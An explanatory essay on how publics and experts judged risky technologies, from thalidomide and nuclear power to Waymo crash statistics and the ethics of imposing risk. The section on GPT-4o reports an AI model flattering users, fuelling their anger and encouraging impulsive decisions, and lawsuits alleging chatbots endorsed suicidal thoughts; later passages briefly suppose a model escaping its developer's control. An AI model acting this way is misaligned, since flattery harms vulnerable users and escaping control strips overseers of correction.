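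Kelsey asked for better studies and kept asking despite heavy pressure from the company. After reading Florence's letter, she wanted to know about the nerve damage. She had once studied how quinine affected adult rabbits and their fetuses differently, so she wondered what thalidomide might do in pregnancy. The company still had no good answer when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with very short or missing limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in November 1961, and four months later the American company gave up its application.

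Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000 worldwide and about 17 in the United States. For Germany, WETA gives more than 2,500, while the website A Mighty Girl gives 5,000 to 7,000, of whom only 40% survived. WETA's figure may count only survivors, since 40% of the higher range is 2,000 to 2,800. The secretary of the Thalidomide Society, a British charity, told The Independent that Kelsey might have prevented well over 16,000 American cases, a rough guess based on what happened in Britain and Germany.

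Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the company had already given doctors samples to try on patients. Thousands of people took them without knowing the danger, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* explains. A limited release to selected customers exposes fewer people than a general one, but those people need to know that they are part of a test. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to describe side effects accurately in advertisements.

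The US fared better than Germany with thalidomide because it had a reviewer who could reject the drug and a law that put the burden of proof on the seller. Public caution was not the reason, since most Americans had never heard of the drug. Chance also played a part. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it a stroke of luck that the application reached Kelsey's desk. A less demanding reviewer might have approved the drug, which doctors in dozens of countries already trusted.

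### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o that users liked but its testers had doubts about. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

For the reinforcement learning in this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. The resulting model was sycophantic, trying to please users even when it should have disagreed. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

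Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later said "this was the wrong call". The company completed the release by 25 April and began restoring the earlier version three days later.

The testers' warning was right but vague. The uneasy testers had mostly noticed the tone and style, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at launch. A manager could reasonably have read their comments as a matter of taste. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over concerns like these even when its measurements look good. It also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their relationship with the chatbot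 would develop over time.

### Bringing GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to the older model. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model these customers wanted back and gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

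The protesters may have had good reasons. GPT-4o had a warm conversational style, and someone who used it for fiction might value that highly and never need help in a crisis. But the protesters were a small, vocal group, and most US adults in Pew's survey were worried about AI leading to a loss of human connection, so the protest is not good evidence of public opinion.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still build products with it. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure understates the model's appeal because only paying subscribers had been able to choose it since August. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

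### How much harm have chatbots done?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentages of users who showed signs of serious distress or dependence. The last column of the table below applies these percentages to the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Out of 500 million users |
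|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 500 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, its detection methods produce false alarms, and that small changes in method could change the results considerably. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without the chatbot, and some might have fared worse.

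The figures do show how many vulnerable people a single update can reach. OpenAI's own testing also suggests that the earlier safeguards were weak. In a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations that OpenAI designed and scored itself, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the October version 92% of the time. Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI later said that recognising risks that become clear only over time was still a difficult, long-term challenge.

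Experiments provide some evidence that flattery itself does harm. In 2025 Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues tested how 1,604 people responded to AI advice about personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were short-term and much milder than anything in the lawsuits against OpenAI, but they show that flattery can make users more satisfied with advice while making the advice worse.

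The most serious accusations are still unproven. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that the company could have stopped the dangerous conversations but did not, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

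State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent.

Judges have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the family try to prove its case but does not decide whether the chatbot was to blame. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon believes conversations with ChatGPT convinced his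 son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. None of these lawsuits is known to have reached a verdict.

OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts, and that its products have sometimes responded badly to people in crisis. The families still have to show that those failures caused a death, which is hard in a single case because suicide usually has several causes. A doctor in 1955 could not have proved that cigarettes caused a particular patient's cancer either. Doll and Hill avoided this problem by comparing large groups. A similar study of chatbots would need records of who used them, how much, and what happened afterwards, and the companies hold most of the usage records.

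### Why some mistakes last for decades

The time between a warning and a correction varied enormously:

| Product | Early expert warning | Correction | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1922 | Limits on lead in the 1970s | About 50 years |
| Cigarettes in the US | 1950 | Smoking falls steadily after 1972 | More than 20 years |
| Thalidomide in Germany | December 1960 | Withdrawal in November 1961 | 11 months |
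| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Rollback the same month | Days |

The speed of the correction depended heavily on how easy the harm was to see. Thalidomide's injuries were visible at birth, within months of the mother taking the drug, and were otherwise very rare. Lung cancer appeared decades after people started smoking, and lead lowered the IQ of children who seemed healthy by a few points. In every case the benefit came first, and people could judge a smoother engine, a cigarette or a night's sleep for themselves. The harm became clear only when someone collected records from many people.

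The quick rollback of the GPT-4o update is less reassuring than it looks. Any user can see flattery on the screen and take a screenshot of it. But if some people are slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing touch with friends, they and the company may not notice for years, and they may rate the product highly in the meantime.

Sellers made the wait longer when they could influence the evidence. The petrol and tobacco industries paid for much of the research on their own products, which let them present a disagreement between independent scientists and hired ones as ordinary scientific uncertainty. AI companies have a similar advantage even without hiring doubters, because outsiders need the companies' permission to study most chatbot conversations. The companies can also influence public opinion directly, through advertising and their chatbots.

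Listening to experts would not always have protected the public, because some experts were wrong too. A specialist committee cleared leaded petrol, a great statistician doubted the case against smoking, and doctors in dozens of countries trusted thalidomide. It is easy to see only in hindsight that Hamilton, Doll and Kelsey were the experts to follow. At the time, it would have been more useful to ask who had paid for a study and whether it had lasted long enough to detect the harm in question.

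American opinion about AI in general is now closer to the alarm over leaded petrol in 1925 than to the comfort that followed. That alarm faded after officials declared the petrol safe on the basis of a short study, and almost nobody outside the industry checked its safety again for decades. A regulator that clears an AI model after a few weeks of testing could make the same mistake unless independent researchers keep studying its users.

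## When has public comfort lagged behind the evidence?

Leaded petrol went back on sale after a short study had reassured almost everyone. But large parts of the public kept resisting some other technologies, most famously nuclear power, genetically modified crops and driverless cars, after the evidence had become reassuring. People misjudged some of the dangers in each case, though many also had concerns that a good safety record can't resolve, such as who would profit or who would have to live with the waste.

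### Nuclear power and Germany's phase-out

Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data used published estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution to compare energy sources by the number of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity produced. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Energy source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
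| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. Researchers still disagree about how many cancers Chernobyl caused, and Ritchie used a low estimate. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament put the deaths at up to 60,000. Even that number would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors had generated nearly 100,000 terawatt-hours by 2021. Coal would still be about 40 times as deadly.

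Two months after Fukushima, a poll in 24 countries found that 79% of Germans opposed nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors the previous autumn, but it now closed eight of them, and parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that this decision cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They compared these predictions with actual output and found that coal plants and imported electricity had made up most of the lost output.

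The economists' first version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), gave a higher figure of about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Together these figures imply a value of about $8 million per life, and a lower value would make the total much smaller for the same number of deaths. The number of deaths is easier to check. German reactors produced about 64 terawatt-hours less in 2017 than in 2010, and at Ritchie's rate, replacing all of that with coal would have killed about 1,600 people a year. If imports and cleaner plants covered part of the gap, 1,100 is plausible.

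Defenders of the phase-out reply that renewable energy replaced the reactors. Germany's renewable output more than doubled between 2010 and 2019, while its coal output fell. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind turbines and solar panels could have replaced even more coal. The reply answers the criticism only if closing the reactors made Germany build renewables faster, which is possible and which an hourly comparison of power plants would not detect.

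Jarvis and colleagues also considered the accidents that Germany may have avoided. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion. The German closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so they would be worth it only if they prevented an accident as costly as Fukushima every 22 to 58 years. The world has had two accidents on that scale in about 19,000 reactor-years, or one every 950 years for the ten reactors Germany had closed by the end of 2017. An accident near a large German city could cost much more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost at least 16 times as much to justify the closures.

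Many Germans may have misjudged coal more than nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the study's economists think the public only partly understands how much harm air pollution does. Nobody can identify a particular person killed by coal smoke, while a nuclear accident stays in the news for months.

People also had reasons to worry about nuclear power that a death rate leaves out. The Fukushima accident forced about 160,000 people from their homes. Germany still has nowhere to permanently store its most dangerous waste, and water is leaking into Asse, an old salt mine where it put less dangerous waste. Someone could accept every figure in Ritchie's comparison and still think it wrong to leave this problem to later generations. The waste problem is a better argument against building new reactors than for closing working ones,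 since the existing waste has to be stored either way. The South Korean panel on Shin-Kori made the same distinction when it chose to finish two reactors but favoured less nuclear power later.

In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, as Germany's last reactors closed, 59% of Germans said that abandoning nuclear power was wrong and 34% said it was right. The evidence on safety had hardly changed since 2011, but Russia had invaded Ukraine and gas had become expensive. People probably grew more comfortable with nuclear power because they needed the electricity.

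### Genetically modified crops

In 2014 Pew asked US adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science whether genetically modified (GM) foods were safe to eat. Among the scientists, 88% said yes, compared with 37% of the public. This gap was the widest among the 13 issues Pew compared. Two-thirds of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects.

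Most of those scientists worked in other fields, so their confidence is weaker evidence than a review by specialists. The US National Academies published such a review in 2016 after considering about 900 studies. It found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than other crops. It did support concern about how farmers grew GM crops, because it found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem on farms.

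Britain held a national debate, called GM Nation?, in the summer of 2003. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government promised to consider ordinary people's views as well as expert advice before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and the organisers received more than 36,000 responses. Of the respondents, 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food and 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Friends of the Earth called public rejection the debate's "overwhelming conclusion" in a statement published by GMWatch (2003).

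People with strong opinions are more likely to attend a meeting about GM crops on a summer evening. To check for this bias, *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared responses from the debate with those of a representative sample. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that the independent evaluators concluded the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. The organisers had also run small discussion groups with members of the general public, which they first presented as a control group. After critics questioned this, the organisers played down the claim that these groups showed the open debate to be representative, according to The Open University.

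The representative survey, Ipsos' *GM Food*, interviewed 1,363 people at home. It found that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food. But 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries, and 44% that they could benefit the environment. 79% wanted organisations separate from the government to regulate GM food. People who gave these answers might have accepted some GM crops under a regulator they trusted.

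People in Britain had a recent reason for distrust. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter by the debate's evaluators, links the controversy over GM food to the BSE (mad cow disease) disaster, which it treats as one of several failures by government and companies. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably given some of them a fatal brain disease. After that, an official statement that GM food was safe was weaker evidence.

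Results from three years of field trials, published in October 2003, partly supported the environmental worries. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while GM maize fields had more. In 2004 the government approved only the maize, and its manufacturer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions of approval made it uneconomic. The government would have had less reason to study these effects if it had treated opposition as simply a mistake about food safety.

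### Did opposition to Golden Rice cost lives?

Golden Rice is the example supporters of GM crops cite most often. Scientists announced it in 2000 after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to use the rice without a licence fee. This removed one common objection to GM crops, but campaigners still opposed the rice.

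The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing golden rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade. They assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s and that the authorities could have approved it then. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover countered in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because breeders had not yet produced a version that yielded as much as the varieties farmers already grew. The first version also contained far less beta-carotene than a 2005 version.

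Both accounts could be partly right. Strict rules and hostile campaigns can slow breeding by making field trials expensive, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. But opposition is responsible only for the harm from the delay it added. If breeding problems caused most of the wait, the true figure is far below 1.4 million. Vitamin capsules also reach many of the same children, which would lower the figure further. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, so opponents more clearly caused the delay that followed.

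### Driverless cars and fear

The American motoring organisation AAA has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles every year since 2016. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Teslarati (2024) and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) report the results:

| Year of AAA survey | US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle |
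|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The 2018 figure was up from 63% in an earlier survey. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian that March, which probably explains much of the rise. In 2016 almost nobody could ride in a driverless car and there was no large safety record, so fear was reasonable. That fear became harder to defend as the record grew, at least for Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to more than ten cities.

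People's trust in self-driving cars has not grown with Waymo's mileage. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which covers about 2,000 respondents a year, reports that comfort with fully automated taxis and private cars declined over that period, while comfort with automated trains rose. Drivers increasingly trusted partial automation, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must keep watching. Partial automation has its own danger, because watching a car drive itself is monotonous and many people stop paying attention.

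Public comfort may have grown since then. The share of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% of adults who had already ridden in a driverless car would feel extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may reassure people, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used such a service.

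### How Waymo compares with human drivers

To judge whether a driverless car is safe, researchers need to know how often human drivers crash over the same distance on similar roads. The comparison is difficult because, until June 2025, companies had to report even small bumps to the federal government, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the companies' reports and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies would or might have led to a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had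 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

Waymo's method instead starts with police records from the counties where it operates, then adds crashes to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would have about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. Both methods leave out motorways.

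| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles studied | About 50 million | 170.7 million |
| Waymo cars | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.90 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 1.27 | 7.47 |
| Difference in San Francisco | 76% lower | 90% lower |

The two benchmarks for San Francisco differ almost sixfold, mainly because they cover different areas and treat unreported crashes differently, but Waymo has a large advantage under both. Other comparisons also favour Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a peer-reviewed series that grew from 7.1 million to 56.7 million miles, in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites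 insurance records over 25.3 million miles that show 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. In September 2026 Waymo extended its own comparison to 270 million miles and reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For all crashes in the IIHS study, the 95% interval for Waymo's crash rate is 60% to 75% lower than human drivers' rate, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's estimated rate was 19% higher, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes.

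Deaths are even rarer. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over 50 million miles. A company no safer than the average human driver would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo's larger mileage total provides more evidence, but its published category combines deaths with serious injuries.

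Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of Waymo's driverless crashes in the IIHS study involved a car with no occupants. Jang calculated that, across all companies, this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars had driven only on city roads that the company had mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

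### How Cruise lost its permit

In August 2023, California let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected that the cars got in its way. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

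The department said Cruise had shown officials only the video up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. A law firm Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

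A single crash is weak evidence of how safe a company's cars are, and a human driver had started this one. The poor disclosure did more lasting damage because regulators learn about most crashes from the companies themselves. Once they catch a company leaving out the worst part of one crash, they have to doubt its other reports.

In this case the distrust may also have been justified by the risk. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's crash rate in San Francisco was well above that of human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's was below it, though the comparison covered only about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles. But a regulator could not have learned from a survey about "self-driving cars" which company people had reason to fear.

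### Objections that crash rates don't answer

Most people who worry about driverless cars seem to be thinking about safety. In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 81% of drivers were extremely or very concerned about a fully automated car malfunctioning. Many have heard about behaviour that crash rates leave out. The foundation lists robotaxis driving past stopped school buses, through active police scenes and into illegal U-turns. Passing a stopped school bus breaks a rule that protects children even if the car hits no one, and every car with the same software may do it. In 2026 federal investigators also examined a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

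The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" deaths caused by human drivers. This double standard is partly defensible, because pedestrians did not choose to share the road with a company's experiment and courts can punish a drunk driver more easily than software.

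Other objections would remain even if the cars never crashed. *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, from hi-tech.ua, describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans in which 42% said they would refuse to use a robotaxi even if it were completely safe. According to the Greater London Authority, Londoners' most common worries about using one were unexpected situations (48%) and collisions (41%), while 25% named job losses. Yet *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. The London question was about using the vehicles, which may have led people to think more about their own safety than about taxi drivers' jobs.

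Some people want more control over the companies. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stricter standards and more accountability from the firms. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, a city supervisor asked the state to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Better crash figures would not satisfy someone who thinks residents should have voted before the cars arrived.

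### What the historical cases can tell us about AI

Supporters of faster AI deployment can cite Germany's reactors, and supporters of slower deployment can cite leaded petrol, cigarettes or thalidomide. These cases do not show how often the public is right, because nobody picked them at random. Historians write much more about technologies that caused a scandal or a bitter argument than about the many products that the public and experts both judged correctly.

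Successful public caution can also go unrecognized, because nobody sees the harm people avoided by refusing a dangerous product. Their refusal may look like needless fear, whereas accepting one eventually produces victims who show the mistake. Americans know what they escaped with thalidomide only because other countries sold it. Companies release AI models in much of the world at about the same time, so there may be no country to serve as a comparison.

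Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. In most of these cases, informed people had something real to argue about:

| Case | What was uncertain at the time | Harm that nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Whether small amounts of lead in exhaust hurt anyone | Damage to children's brains |
| Cigarettes | Whether something else caused both smoking and cancer | Deaths from smoking |
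| Thalidomide | Whether it was safe in pregnancy, which few had asked | Birth injuries |
| German nuclear power | How likely and how costly another accident was | Deaths from coal pollution |
| GM crops | Effects on wildlife, and when Golden Rice would be ready | Any blindness and deaths the rice would have prevented |
| Driverless cars | Which human drivers to compare them with | Deaths and injuries in crashes that safer cars would have avoided |

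Too much caution and too much comfort can both kill people, but some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A regulator can suspend a robotaxi service in a day and can later allow it again. Germany could not easily reopen a reactor after dismantling had begun. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. A model that escaped its developer's control might also be impossible to withdraw.

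The cases are most useful for finding questions to ask about a new AI model, and these questions apply even if AI is unlike petrol or rice. A regulator can ask who paid for a study, whether it lasted long enough, and whether people object to the danger itself or to something that a safety test doesn't measure.

Researchers could also evaluate other AI systems that do a familiar job the way they evaluate driverless cars. They could compare an AI that reads X-rays with radiologists, much as they compare Waymo with human drivers, because people already do the work and the mistakes are common enough to count. There is no such human benchmark for a swarm of AI agents taking over computers across the internet.

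Even a long record without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose companies release 100 frontier models without a disaster. If each release had carried a 3% chance of one, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding it all 100 times, so no one could confidently rule out a risk that large. The next model would also probably be more capable than any of the previous 100.

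## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf?

A company that releases a model without being able to rule out a small chance of catastrophe accepts that chance on behalf of everyone the model could harm. Even with better surveys of what people want and better tests of how large the danger is, we would still have to settle who has the right to decide whether to release the model.

### The argument for public comfort

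The moral case for letting public comfort set the pace has three premises:

1. People who face a serious risk are entitled to a say in whether others impose it on them.
2. Frontier AI imposes a serious risk on everyone.
3. Opinion polls report what people would say.

If all three are true, the pace of AI deployment should apparently follow the polls. But "a say" in the first premise could mean a chance to object, a vote that others can outnumber, or a veto, and the argument is much stronger on some of these readings than on others.

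Risk analysts often give the people at risk no say. They multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the benefits. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses an imagined gas leak in a chemical factory to argue that this method leaves out something important. The managers can either send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths and releasing the gas causes ten. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one individual.

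Hansson starts instead from a right not to have other people endanger one's health or property. Other considerations can, and often must, override this right. If every risk needed everyone's consent, a single resident could stop all driving in a town, and the drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal. People would block each other in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Likewise, one person with a veto could stop an AI release that everyone else wanted.

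To find something between ignoring people and giving each of them a veto, Hansson tries out a series of conditions for exposing a person to a risk:

| Condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| The total benefits outweigh the risk | One person can suffer for someone else's gain |
| The person's own benefits outweigh the risk | It would stop all car traffic, since strangers' driving does the person no good |
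| Or several people face the same risk, and the person gains overall from the arrangement | People cannot exchange different risks, as when each of two factories endangers its neighbours to make something the other's neighbours use |
| The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person | A protected class could take nearly all the benefits while another class did the dangerous work |
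| That system also gives the person a fair share of the benefits | Hansson's own proposal, which still needs a definition of "fair" |

Driving can meet the last condition where most people use roads or depend on things that arrive by road. Frontier AI would meet it less easily. A shareholder in an AI company and a translator who loses work to its models face the same chance of a global catastrophe but get very different shares of the benefits, a difference that neither a comfort score nor a risk estimate measures. By Hansson's standard, a government could make the risk more acceptable by sharing the gains more widely, even if the model stayed the same.

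Hansson's condition does not require anyone to consult the public, since an official could in theory work out alone what was fair. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue for consulting people anyway, because listening to those whose lives a system will affect is the only way for developers to treat them as equals, whether or not it improves the result. They also cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision if they thought the process was fair, even when the decision went against them. In one experiment, participants thought the process was fairer when their groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have learned that the original division was good.

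This is a good argument for listening seriously to people, but it doesn't show that their answer should always decide. If the right not to be endangered belongs to each individual, a majority cannot give it up for everyone else. When 60% of people are comfortable with a release, the other 40% still have not agreed to it. Majority comfort is therefore a weaker reason to impose a risk than majority unease is to hold back, although holding back also harms people if the model would have helped to cure them.

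### Does everyone face the risk, and do polls speak for them?

The second premise depends on experts. People can smell a leaking factory, but they can't notice a small chance that an unreleased model will escape its developer's control. Anyone who thinks the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated can reject this premise and still agree that people deserve a say in serious risks. The argument for following the public therefore depends on an expert risk estimate.

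Everyone faces the risk of a global catastrophe, but most other harms affect some people more than others, and a poll gives no extra weight to those with the most to lose.

On the third premise, a person who answers "too fast" hasn't said whether a company should release a particular model. Even a perfect poll would not give anyone permission. When legislators pass a law, they have to choose between definite options and find the money to enforce their choice. Courts can strike the law down, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. Someone answering a pollster faces none of these constraints and may have thought about the question for ten seconds. The South Korean panel on nuclear reactors had much better information, but its vote took effect only because an elected president accepted it.

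Elections are a poor guide to what people think about any one issue. In a Tanner lecture, the political scientist Robert Dahl recalled election night in 1980, when the incoming vice-president told Americans that Ronald Reagan had won a mandate. Dahl called the mandate a myth, because vote totals don't show which of the winner's policies people wanted. Polls reveal more about voters' views on AI, but they don't give anyone the authority that an election does.

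Polls are still useful to the people who do have authority. If polls show year after year that a large majority wants independent safety tests and the legislature does nothing, the legislature may not be representing its voters well. That is a reason to pressure legislators or replace them, but it doesn't entitle a regulator to block a model that the law allows.

### The argument for experts

The case for following expert risk estimates also has three premises:

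1. Some people can estimate the dangers of AI better than others.
2. Decisions based on better estimates lead to better outcomes.
3. The people at risk want good outcomes, so they would want decision-makers to use the better estimates.

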